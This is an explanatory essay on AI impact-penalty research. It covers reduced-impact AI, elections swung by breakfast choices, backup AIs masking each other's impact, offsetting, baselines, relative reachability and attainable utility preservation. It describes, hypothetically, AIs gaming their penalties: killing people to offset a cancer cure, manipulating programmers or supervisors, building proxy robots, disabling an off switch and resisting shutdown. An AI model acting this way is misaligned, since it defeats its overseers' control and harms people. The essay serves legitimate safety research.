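Armstrong and Levinstein give two reasons for excusing the breakfast. One is that many other small events could have decided the election. The other is that nobody could have predicted the result, and they want impact to cover only what someone could predict in advance.

Suppose 1,000 other voters are just as fickle, and each in effect tosses a coin. They tie about 2.5% of the time, and this man's vote decides the result only when they do. If the AI serves apricots knowing that they will make him vote for Alice, her chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51.3%. The breakfast therefore hardly changes the forecast, even if it turns out after the count to have decided the election.

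Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, made a stronger version of this argument in the discussion under Armstrong's 2012 post. In his example, a hurricane forms if an odd number of a million small events happen. As long as one of those events still has a 50% chance of happening, the probability of a hurricane is 50%, whatever anyone does to the others. The commenter wedrifid replied that a capable AI will sometimes be able to predict an effect of its actions. For example, it might answer yes or no to a question about a computer program and thereby prove a theorem that it knows will lead to a new source of energy.

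In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), Armstrong treats the penalty's dependence on the AI's predictions as a safeguard. An AI that cannot distinguish between two futures cannot plan to bring about one rather than the other, and an AI that predicts better than its designers expected is more likely to do nothing.

In Filan's version of the breakfast case, the system can predict the result because it knows that the voter, Charlie, will decide the election. Without the system, Charlie would eat apricots and vote for Alice. Charlie would prefer biscuits, an ordinary breakfast, but would vote for Bob after eating them. Serving biscuits therefore lowers Alice's chance of winning from 1 to 0. If the election were the only feature on the list, R would be 1, the highest value the formula allows. Armstrong and Levinstein's remark about close elections would exempt the biscuits, but their formula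 would still penalize them. Filan reports that impact penalties typically make the system serve apricots.

He is not sure this is a mistake. Any one close election might have gone either way, but a system that may settle many close calls could exert a lot of selection pressure on important features of the world.

Armstrong suggested a stranger variant to Filan. The system can cook a normal breakfast, after which Charlie will vote for Norman, or a mega-breakfast, after which Charlie will vote for Meg. The mega-breakfast is more delicious and nutritious than any other, and so intricate that only this system can make it. Filan's tentative instinct is that the system should make the normal breakfast. If so, he thinks the system should also serve apricots in the original case.

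Someone defending the choice of biscuits could resist this step by choosing a different baseline. Suppose the default is whatever an ordinary cook would have served, and ordinary cooks serve biscuits half the time. Bob then already had an even chance of winning, and the biscuits raise it by 0.5. Meg had no chance, so the mega-breakfast raises hers by 1. This gives some support to the idea that anything could have swung the first election, but it also means the system is penalized less whenever it decides an outcome that was already uncertain.

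### Twenty close elections

Suppose the system cooks breakfast for the deciding voter in twenty separate elections. Without the system, either of two candidates would be equally likely to win each one, and the system can predict which breakfast leads to which result. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of winners, so a system that brings about the one it selected has exerted 20 bits of selection. Anyone who looks at a single election sees only a close race that one voter decided.

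The measures give very different scores depending on whether they treat the elections separately or together:

| Elections the system decides | Largest change in any one election | Largest change in any one combination | Total probability moved | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random breakfasts) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 10 bits |
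| 20 | 0.5 | 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 20 bits |

If the measure is the largest change in any single election, the system is penalized for the first election and the other nineteen add nothing to the penalty. Adding up the changes would solve that problem by giving a total of 10 for all twenty elections. But if the designer first exempts every result that a minor event could have swung, all twenty elections score zero.

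Armstrong and Levinstein's formula compares the probabilities of whole combinations, so it gives a large value when a system decides all twenty features. If the system decides ten and leaves ten to chance, 1,024 combinations remain possible, each with a probability of about one in a thousand, so the formula gives a very small value. With billions of features, many of them unpredictable, no single combination is likely in either world, and the largest change in probability could stay tiny even if the system controlled many features.

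Adding up the changes over all combinations, as Armstrong's 2012 post did, is better. (Armstrong and Levinstein also say softer versions of their maximum could work.) But the total soon saturates, so deciding ten elections scores nearly as much as deciding twenty. KL divergence instead keeps rising by one bit per election. Armstrong and Levinstein reject it because it is infinite when the descriptions of the world include the AI. Coarse features avoid this, as long as the default gives some probability to every combination the AI might bring about.

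The designer also has to record the right features. Suppose the list includes only how many of the twenty elections each party wins, and the system picks a combination with ten wins for each. Each party's expected number of wins is ten with or without the system, so comparing averages would detect no impact. Comparing full forecasts would detect one, because the system raises the probability of a ten–ten split from 17.6% to 100%.

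Detection works well if the reasoner knows which candidates the AI favours. A favoured candidate is certain to win if the AI ran and has an even chance if it did not, so each win by such a candidate doubles the odds that the AI ran. Four wins multiply the odds by 16, which is past the threshold of ten. Weaker influence takes more elections to detect. If the AI could only raise its candidates' chances from 50% to 55%, twenty elections would provide little evidence, but in a thousand elections its candidates would win about 550 instead of 500. The probability of at least 550 wins by chance alone is less than one in a thousand. A reasoner who did not know which candidates the AI favoured would see nothing unusual in these results.

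A system that acts one step at a time needs a penalty that it can pay in instalments. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, shows how to make the instalments add up. Chen proposes a kind of insurance in which an AI agent pays for the extra risk of each action compared with a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. A running total E records the agent's exposure so far, and each action costs

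Φ(E after the action) − Φ(E before it)

where Φ is a function that never falls as exposure grows. When the charges are added together, the intermediate terms cancel, so the agent pays the same however finely it divides its work. If Φ(E) = E² and each election counts as one unit, the first election costs 1, the second 3, and all twenty cost 400.

This works only within a single account. An agent that spread the elections over twenty sessions, or used twenty proxy agents, would incur a penalty of 1 each time, for a total of 20. Chen proposes writing the contract so that it pools such accounts, for example by combining those of all agents under common control. Even if elections were counted together, the penalty would be the same for twenty random breakfasts as for twenty chosen ones, unless the measure of exposure reflected the choice.

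Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison measures the combined impact of one AI's actions, because the world in which the AI never started lacks all twenty of its breakfasts. It does not combine the impacts of different AIs. They list this as a known issue, because a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact even though none of them does alone. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch and say it does not show that the approach has no further problems.

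### Letting a chosen benefit through

A penalty strong enough to stop an AI from deciding elections may also stop it from doing anything useful. A designer could start with the penalty's weight, λ, so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI begins to work. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might stay idle through a million small reductions and jump past the safe range at the next one. There may be no safe range, since even a report that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the future of AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives formal guarantees on how often a system with a recalibrated λ commits violations. This addresses the tuning, but not the possibility that every useful action has a large impact.

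Armstrong and Levinstein would rather exempt the benefit from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device makes the recommendation if the AI is off. A year later, if the recommended stock has beaten all the others, the owners announce it. The AI calculates its impact by comparing only worlds in which they make the announcement. In one, the AI chose well, and in the other, the random device was lucky. The owners get rich in both, so the AI is not penalized for that. It would be penalized for taking over the stock exchange to get the same result, because the exchange is not taken over in the world where the device was lucky.

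The AI raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to something much higher. Making success certain would narrow the outcomes by about 10 bits, as much as deciding ten of the elections, and the exemption would allow all of it. That is acceptable for a stock tip because the owners chose the outcome. An exemption for any message the AI sends would leave that choice to the AI, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that such a message could still be very dangerous.

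As an example with a larger benefit, they imagine using a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and another the vertical, and each acts on the assumption that the other is off. Under that assumption the laser will miss anyway, so each AI can give the correct coordinate without expecting to have much impact. In fact both are on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

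In *High impact from low impact* (2015), Armstrong had already noticed that one of the AIs could build another agent that behaves well only while the assumption holds. His follow-up, *High impact from low impact continued*, calls this a critical flaw. The AI might build a robot that gives the correct coordinate if the other AI is off and does something else if it is on. The AI's impact calculation covers only the case in which the other AI is off, so it doesn't limit what the robot does when the other AI is on.

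## A system with a backup, and a cancer cure whose effects are cancelled

Stuart Armstrong was the first to notice that two AIs can mask each other's impact. Suppose their owners give both of them the same task. Normally the AIs share the work, but if one does nothing, the other does the whole job. Each AI measures its impact by comparing what happens with what would happen if it did nothing. Since the job would get done either way, each scores almost no impact, although together they may change the world a great deal.

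Suppose each AI would succeed with probability 0.99 on its own, and their failures are independent. If both run, the chance of success is 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999. If only one runs, it is 0.99, so each AI's impact is 0.0099. If neither runs, the task never gets done, so the pair's impact is 0.9999, about a hundred times the impact of each AI. With λ at 5, an AI with no backup would lose 4.95 points to the penalty, while each member of the pair would lose about 0.05.

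In general, if each AI succeeds with probability p, its measured impact is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and less than 0.001 when p is 0.999. Once the AIs succeed more than half the time, the penalty shrinks as they get better, which is the opposite of what a safety measure should do. If there were a third AI and all three succeeded with probability 0.99, each one's impact would be about 0.0001.

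The backup doesn't have to be running. If an AI failed to start, its owners would probably switch on another of the same design, and an AI that included this in its forecast would measure its impact against what its replacement would do. In the data centre example, suppose normal cooling earns 10 points, the ice age earns 12, λ is 5, and the two outcomes differ by one unit of impact. If the replacement would cool normally, normal cooling nets 10 points and the ice age nets 7. If the replacement would cause an ice age, causing one has no counterfactual impact and nets 12, while normal cooling prevents an ice age and nets only 5. Either policy is stable once every AI of that design follows it, because departing from it incurs the same 5-point penalty in both cases.

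### Backups in philosophy

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go fairly well, thinking ahead and choosing moves that make a win more likely. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over and play better if Filan starts playing badly, dies or vanishes. Suppose Filan would win 70% of such games and Shin 99%. Removing Filan would then raise his side's chances by 29 percentage points, so a measure that compares outcomes with and without him would class him as optimizing to lose.

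A commenter disputes the example, arguing that if Filan really wanted his side to win, anything short of letting Shin play would be a failure to optimize for that goal. Filan may instead be optimizing for something else, such as winning by himself or having fun. The commenter recognizes that this reasoning could make any behaviour count as optimal, since it perfectly achieves the goal of behaving exactly that way, and would therefore allow only fairly simple goals.

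The commenter admits that the reply has more trouble with Filan not knowing Shin is there. Suppose a woman has spent her life in a room with one button. Everyone has told her, with plenty of convincing evidence, that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it often. Anyone who infers her goal from the results will conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to consider all the worlds she might be in, given her evidence, and weight them by prior beliefs. The commenter thinks these should be her own, which means finding out how she represents the world.

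A backup hides an AI's steering only if whoever forecasts the baseline knows about it, so ignorance of the backup would help an impact penalty. If Filan computed his own impact without knowing about the backup, he would expect his side to forfeit in his absence and would put his impact at 0.7. But a strong optimizer is likely to know about the backup, and the penalty requires it to forecast well in the weather case.

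Filan borrowed the structure of his example from moral philosophy. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) says the principle underlies everyday excuses such as "I had no choice". In Frankfurt's counterexample, a man called Jones decides to do something and does it. Another man, Black, is ready to force him if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise, but never has to step in. Jones could not have avoided the result, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

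If Frankfurt is right, it is doubtful, even as a rule about blame, that a system does no harm of its own when removing it would change nothing.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common answer to Frankfurt, which it calls the flicker of freedom. On this view, Black needs some sign to react to, such as a moment of hesitation, and Jones still controls whether he gives that sign, so he keeps a thin alternative. An impact measure could look for similar flickers, since a world in which the backup took over would differ slightly from one in which it never had to, perhaps by a short delay or a different machine's electricity use. But a list of coarse features leaves out small differences like these.

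Philosophers of causation have the same problem. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* starts with a girl, Suzy, who throws a rock at a bottle. Her throw seems to have caused the bottle to shatter because the bottle would not have shattered without it. But if a boy would have thrown his own rock had Suzy not thrown hers, her throw is still the cause, even though the bottle would have shattered without it. Philosophers call this preemption. If both children throw and their rocks hit at the same time, each hard enough to break the bottle, they call it overdetermination.

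David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory in 1973, could handle some cases of preemption by following a chain of steps. Once Suzy's rock is in the air and the boy has put his down, the shattering depends on her rock. The chain doesn't help in the Go game, because Shin is ready to take over at every move. Doubts about preemption later led Lewis to revise the theory radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Hitchcock (2007) finds none of the many attempts to deal with preemption and overdetermination entirely satisfactory.

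Andreas and Guenther (2022) propose a test that keeps the cause in place. They delete the information about whether the effect happened from a model of the situation, then check whether the cause is enough to bring it about. Suzy's throw passes whether or not the boy is there, and so would each of the two AIs. But the test gives only a yes or no for one cause and one event, so to turn it into a penalty, a designer would still have to list the events that matter and give each one a size.

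### Removing the whole group

The obvious reply is to measure the impact of all the AIs together. Armstrong and Levinstein's patch partly does this by making each AI indifferent to the others. If each AI assumes that the other is off, the backup no longer masks its impact, and the measured value rises from 0.0099 to 0.99.

However, Armstrong and Levinstein use the same assumption in their asteroid example to let a large effect through. There the laser hits only if both AIs give a correct coordinate, so an AI that assumes the other is off expects to change nothing. If each coordinate is right with probability 0.99, the different ways of measuring compare as follows:

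| Task | One AI's impact, with the other on | One AI's impact, assuming the other is off | Impact of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either AI can do it | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| It takes both AIs | 0.9801 | 0 | 0.9801 |

Each way of measuring a single AI's impact misses one of the tasks, but measuring the pair's joint impact catches both. The designer therefore has to define which AIs belong to the group. This is easy for two AIs that the same company starts at the same time, because the company can send both start signals along one wire and compare the actual world with one in which the wire fails. It is harder if a competitor owns the backup. Chen's insurance contract, for example, pools agents under common control, which would exclude a competitor's AI.

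The designer also can't solve this by leaving everyone who might step in out of the baseline. If a hospital's AI did not do the accounts, human accountants would. Without the AI or any accountants, the baseline hospital has no accounts, so the AI would be heavily penalized for routine work. The designer could leave out only the systems that share the AI's flaw, since that flaw is what the designer fears, but nobody knows in advance which systems share it. Two AIs with different flaws can also still act as each other's backup.

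The designer must also divide up the penalty. One method from game theory is the Shapley value, which is the average of what a member adds across every possible order of switching the members on. If either of two AIs can do the task alone, the first one switched on adds 0.99 and the second adds 0.0099, so each one's share is about 0.5. If the task takes both AIs, each share is about 0.49. This works for both rows of the table, but each share shrinks as the group grows. With a thousand interchangeable AIs, each share is about 0.001, so each AI once again has little reason to hold back.

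Penalizing every member for the whole group's impact would keep the penalty high. But an AI that did nothing would then be penalized for whatever the others did, and could reduce its penalty by stopping them, even if their work was useful. The starting-state baseline has a similar effect. It would penalize the two AIs because it doesn't depend on whether someone else would have made the same change, but for the same reason it also penalizes a system for changes that other people make.

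### Curing cancer without changing the death rate

An AI can also lower its measured impact by cancelling the difference it has made, which is called offsetting. Suppose cancer kills 100 people a year in some city, and the designer counts a change of 100 in the city's annual deaths as one unit of impact. An AI earns 10 points for curing cancer. With λ at 5, the cure alone nets 5 points because the drop in deaths incurs a penalty of 5. If the AI also kills 100 people, annual deaths return to their old level and it keeps all 10 points. Raising λ to 20 strengthens the incentive to kill, since the cure alone now nets −10 and the cure with the killings still nets 10.

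A list of individual residents would reveal this plan, because 100 patients survive and 100 other people die in their place. But if the AI earned its points as soon as it cured the patients, it could then kill those same 100 patients. Everyone on the list would end up as they would have without the AI.

Less gruesome tasks have the same problem. Suppose an AI paints a car pink. The owner notices, says so and posts about it online, which changes many people's memories and many computers in ways that are hard to undo. The AI could reduce its impact by tricking the owner into not noticing the new colour, but that would defeat the purpose of the job, which was to give the owner a car they could see was pink.

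The designer could exempt every consequence of completing the task from the penalty. But if the AI paints the car with tiny self-replicating machines, their spread is also a consequence of the paint job, so the exemption might cover it. The designer could instead exempt only typical consequences, since most ways of painting a car pink lead the owner to notice and very few fill the neighbourhood with machines. This doesn't work for an AI that has to shut down a nuclear plant, because the AI should prevent any release of radiation, even if a typical shutdown releases some. Whether a consequence should be allowed or prevented seems to depend on what people want.

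An AI can go further and actively keep the rest of the world on its baseline. It might alter its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done if the AI had stayed idle. In the extreme case, it would spread across galaxies to hold everything in the expected state. This would take an enormous amount of steering, but if it worked, the AI's measured impact would be almost zero.

People's reactions are particularly hard to handle. If the penalty counts them, the AI has a reason to control them. An AI that expects to be asked tomorrow for a new ice age might persuade its supervisor to ask it to set the table instead. If the penalty leaves people's reactions out, the AI has a reason to work through people, for example by talking them into building a dangerous machine that it would be heavily penalized for building itself. A designer could try to penalize only manipulation, but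 would then have to say how it differs from ordinary influence.

### Sushi, a vase and a nuclear plant

Whether an AI interferes with other people or undoes its own work depends largely on the baseline. Three small cases bring out the differences.

- In a conveyor-belt restaurant, a robot has to cross the room. A dish of sushi is moving towards a hungry diner, and the robot should leave it alone.
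- A vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break. The robot's task is to take it off, and it should then leave it off.
- A system has nearly finished a nuclear plant, which will soon start up. Without safety features, which the system has not yet built, the plant will release dangerous radiation. The system should add them. (The AI researcher Adam Gleave suggested this case.)

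| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the dish away | leaves the vase off the belt | adds the safety features |
| Inaction | leaves the dish | puts the vase back | adds the safety features |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the dish | leaves the vase off the belt | leaves the safety features out |

The starting-state baseline includes an uneaten dish of sushi, so the robot is penalized if the diner eats it. The inaction baseline includes a broken vase, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. After getting its reward for taking the vase off the belt, the robot can end this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, where it breaks.

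The stepwise baseline removes that incentive because it resets at every step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it off. At the nuclear plant, however, doing nothing now leads to radiation, so the radiation is the default and preventing it counts as impact. The system may already have been penalized for the radiation at the step when it made the plant able to run, but adding the safety features does not remove that penalty.

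*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a household example. A robot has to go to the shop and opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose breaking the vase counts as one unit of impact and λ is 5. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs a 5-point penalty when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the robot stopped there. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove the penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it. The inaction baseline keeps comparing the house with one in which the door stayed shut, so the robot can still avoid the penalty by closing the door. Similarly, a car with a stepwise baseline would incur the penalty for hitting a pedestrian when it accelerated towards a crossing, and would then have no reason to stop at the red light.

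The stepwise method can also penalize a system for harm it plans to avoid. Lindner and colleagues point out that the method assumes the system acts once and then stops, so when a robot jumps, the forecast leaves out its planned landing. They suggest basing the forecast on the system's actual plan instead. The method can also penalize too little. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car on a winding road would get no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, because if it did nothing it would soon crash and spill the coffee anyway.

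### Testing the baselines

In the 2019 revision of their work on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues built the sushi and vase cases as gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time. They combined each of the three baselines with three ways of measuring distance from it. One of these, relative reachability, measures how many situations the agent can no longer bring about. For each combination they tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that worked best. Each test was scored 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the fault it was designed to detect.

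An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure both lowered the score to 0, because the agent took the sushi off the belt. The remaining measure, which tracked only how hard it was to get back to the baseline state, did no harm with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never get back to the start and so the penalty was always at its maximum. With either inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1.

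In the vase test, the agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, the agent scored 0 under most of the measures that penalized taking the vase off the belt, because it put the vase back. Some versions penalized only irreversible losses, which did not include taking the vase off, so the agent had nothing to offset. All the versions with a stepwise baseline did well.

The researchers chose λ by checking which value gave the behaviour they wanted, so a success shows only that some weight works. The failures are stronger evidence, because none of the eight weights prevented them. In the sushi test, for example, the agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touched the dish, so even a small penalty could determine whether it did.

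Another test included an off switch that would end the run before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options and left it alone when the penalty also counted gained options. But penalizing gains also makes it harder for an agent to improve anything.

### Leaving room for the next task

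By 2020, the same research group had come to reject the stepwise baseline. Their new proposal assumes that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns extra reward for staying able to do possible future tasks, and the designer doesn't have to list the side effects. Each future task is to reach a particular state of the environment, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

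On its own, this reward would make the agent take the sushi away from the diner, because some future task might involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both have reached the goal. In an environment without chance, the extra reward is roughly

β × the average, over all goals, of γ^max(N, N′)

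where N is the number of steps the real agent would need to reach a goal and N′ is the number the idle agent would need. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter, and γ is slightly less than 1, so slower routes earn less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the idle agent could put flowers in the vase in 10 steps. That task is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If the real agent could do it in 4 steps, the value would still be 0.90, since it has to wait for the idle one. If it has broken the vase, the value is 0. For a task that needs the sushi, the value is 0 whatever the real agent does, because the diner eats the sushi in the idle agent's world. The real agent gains nothing by saving it.

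This also proves that the agent has no incentive to interfere. The larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, so no behaviour can earn more of the extra reward than doing nothing. Any action the agent takes must therefore serve the current task.

The method worked in small gridworlds. When the researchers computed the reward for future tasks directly, the agent never took the sushi if the calculation included the idle agent, but took it in every run otherwise. With or without the idle agent, it caused no side effects in three other tests that required avoiding a vase or moving boxes without getting them stuck. The agent was less reliable when a neural network estimated the reward. It interfered with the sushi an average of 0.05 times per run with the idle agent included and 0.64 times without it. In a puzzle with three boxes, which was too large for the direct method, it caused about one side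 effect per run, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

The proof covers only environments without chance. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. Krakovna and colleagues want the robot to let that happen in the unlucky case, and not to break the vase in the other nine. To do this, the robot would have to compare the real world with one in which it does nothing and the visitor has the same luck. A simulation can replay the same random numbers, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. This kind of comparison also makes every action look drastic when the weather is involved. Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities, which helps with the weather but gives up the matched luck that Krakovna and colleagues wanted.

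### Which effects belong to the task

The 2020 proposal returned to the ordinary inaction baseline, so it had to address the problem of the robot putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues argue that offsetting is good when it cancels an effect that isn't part of the task, such as the front door being left open, but bad when it cancels the result the owner wanted, as putting the vase back does.

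They suggest making this distinction through the task reward, by giving the reward for as long as the result lasts. Suppose the penalty takes 1 point from the robot for every step in which the vase stays whole. If the robot gets a single reward for taking the vase off the belt, it saves 1 point per step by putting it back. If it instead gets 2 points for every step in which the vase is whole, putting it back loses 2 points per step and saves only 1.

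This is harder for the cancer cure. A designer could reward the AI for every day that its patients stay alive and free of cancer, which would protect the patients. The AI could still keep the death rate constant by killing other people, since the reward doesn't cover them. Lindner and colleagues note more generally that a task usually has more consequences than a designer can reward one by one, and that the AI can still offset any that go unrewarded.

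In 2021 they called offsetting an unsolved problem and raised three more objections to the 2020 fix. A reward large enough to stop the AI from undoing its work may also make it ignore the side effects of keeping that work in place. Some tasks have no finished state to reward, because reward builds up along the way. An AI that keeps earning reward after the job is done has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

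Lindner and colleagues would instead draw a diagram of what causes what. The AI must not interfere with anything that the completed task causes, but it may offset everything else. This deals well with the pink car. The car's new colour causes the owner to notice, so the AI has to let that happen. The self-replicating machines spread because of how the car was painted, not because it is pink, so the AI may stop them. But if the task is to get a nuclear plant running and the plant has no safety features, the completed task causes a release of radiation, and the AI must not offset it. To avoid this, the designer would have to think of the radiation in advance and define the task as getting a plant to run safely.

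## Penalizing changes in what the agent could achieve

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical argument for limiting impact that does not depend on any particular baseline. It models a system working for a person who cares about several features of the world but has included only some of them in the system's goal. Because resources are limited, beyond a certain point the system can raise the features in its goal only by lowering others.

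Their example is a website that recommends content. The owner cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of four scores, one for each. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose that no score can fall below zero and that the four scores start at 1, 7, 5 and 5, for a total of 18. A system that maximizes revenue plus engagement will end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The sum it maximizes rises from 8 to about 14.1, but the total value of the site falls from 18 to about 14.1.

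Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles on a final state, every feature missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If any of these features were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in its goal.

Their main theorem shows that the system will eventually push the world below any level of value, however low, if two conditions hold. At least one missing feature must be able to fall far enough, and for any given level of value, the possible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the last or displaces more of something else. The condition would fail if a unit of revenue were always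 worth twice the diversity it displaced, because the trade would then always be worthwhile.

Suppose the system has to leave the missing features, diversity and well-being, fixed at 5. The best it can do is bring revenue and engagement to 5 each, which raises the total from 18 to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in general, if the goal correctly values the features it includes and nothing else changes, every gain by the system's measure is a real gain.

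The restriction can also block improvements. If the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so a system that must leave them unchanged can't improve anything. People can avoid this by changing the goal in stages. If the goal covers revenue and diversity first, and then engagement and well-being, the system brings all four scores to 5, two at a time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated changes of this kind lead to the best possible state, provided people choose the right features each time.

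The proof assumes that the system can hold constant a large set of features that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this a difficult problem, and impact measures are meant to solve it.

### From changed states to changed abilities

One way to protect unlisted features is to penalize the agent for losing the ability to restore them. Relative reachability, introduced by Krakovna and colleagues, starts by scoring how easily the agent can get from its present state to every other state. A state N steps away scores γ^N, where γ is at most 1, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty is the average drop in these scores compared with the baseline:

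d = the average, over all states x, of max(reachability of x from the baseline − reachability of x from the current state, 0)

The maximum with zero means that new options don't cancel lost ones.

The simpler measure, which is how hard it is to return to the baseline state, reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it gives a robot that has broken one vase no reason to spare another ninety-nine. In one of the researchers' gridworlds, an agent had to push a box out of its way. Whichever way it pushed the box, it could not restore the original layout, but pushing it into a corner ruled out far more future layouts. The simpler measure penalized both pushes equally, and the agent took the shorter route and left the box in the corner. Relative reachability penalized the push into the corner more heavily.

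Averaging over states does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a room holds ten vases, and a state is a list of which are whole. With γ at 1, a robot that has broken none can reach all 1,024 states. Breaking one vase leaves 512, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75. Each vase adds half as much penalty as the one before, so the tenth adds only about 0.001, though the owner may value all ten equally.

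Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which the agent does not try to earn. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn them. With one auxiliary reward for keeping each vase whole, every broken vase lowers the average by the same amount. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the agent's total reward as

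R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a), the attainable utility of auxiliary reward i, is the total of that reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then did its best to earn it. Each term in the upper sum is the change in one attainable utility compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the lower sum expresses the total change as a share of what the agent could already achieve.

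In the vase example, suppose the two auxiliary rewards are for keeping flowers in the vase and for stacking boxes by the window. If the robot does nothing for a step, it could still earn 10 from each. The direct route breaks the vase and reduces the flower reward to 0, so the change is 10 out of 20, or 0.5. The detour takes some time and reduces the flower reward to 9.5, a change of 0.025. If λ is 5 and the task reward is 10 for the direct route and 9 for the detour, the direct route nets 7.5 and the detour about 8.9.

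Because the formula takes absolute values, it penalizes gains as well as losses. If the robot stole a key to a warehouse and could then earn 20 from stacking boxes, it would incur the same penalty as for breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because avoiding shutdown increases nearly all of an agent's attainable utilities, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

### The argument from power

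Alexander Turner, who developed AUP, later argued that the penalty on gains matters most. A system built to make paperclips can harm people without being hostile to them, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, and a system that takes enough of them leaves people unable to pursue their own goals. Turner conjectured that flawed goals tend to make catastrophic behaviour optimal because they give an agent a reason to gain power, meaning a general ability to achieve goals. If the penalty for gaining power outweighs the benefit to the agent, the motive for catastrophe disappears without anyone having to describe human values.

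In 2020 Turner put the probability of the conjecture at 70%. If it was true, he was 85% confident that an agent correctly penalized for gaining power would not cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives about a 60% chance that both hold. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

The conjecture leaves out harm that a goal rewards directly. A system that has to clear weeds from a reservoir might poison the water with chemicals it already controls, without needing any extra power. A penalty on power would also restrain a system with good aims. Turner accepted that nobody could use a penalized system to stop other dangerous AIs single-handedly, since that would take a great deal of power.

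### Does the weather still matter?

A measure based on abilities is less sensitive to the butterfly effect. When the system in the data centre turns on a fan, it changes next year's weather, but it could still cool the building, stack boxes or water plants about as well as before. Its attainable utilities hardly change, so the penalty is small. The penalty stays small even if an auxiliary reward depends on rain on a particular day next year, because an attainable utility is an expected value. If the system can neither foresee nor control the rain that day, its expected reward is the same with or without the fan.

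Krakovna raised a different objection. She expects most randomly chosen auxiliary rewards to depend on things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. As an invented example, suppose a robot has 100 auxiliary rewards, each worth 10 if it does nothing. One depends on the vase, and the other 99 depend on how the air in the room is arranged over the next minute, which the robot can influence. Breaking the vase removes 10 out of 1,000, for a measured impact of 0.01. Opening a window changes each of the other 99 rewards by 1, for an impact of 0.099, about ten times as large. If a detour around the vase lowers the robot's reward by 1 point, λ would have to exceed 100 to make the robot take it. The penalty for opening a window would then be about 10 points.

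Turner replied that a real agent's auxiliary rewards would apply to what it observes, and it does not observe molecules. If a reward favours blue in the agent's camera image and someone paints part of a wall yellow, the agent can point the camera somewhere else, so its attainable utility barely changes. Turner also expected the content of the rewards to matter less for very capable agents, because power helps an agent earn nearly any reward. For example, taking over a power station would make an agent better at both arranging air and protecting vases. He suggested that a single auxiliary reward for staying switched on might be enough.

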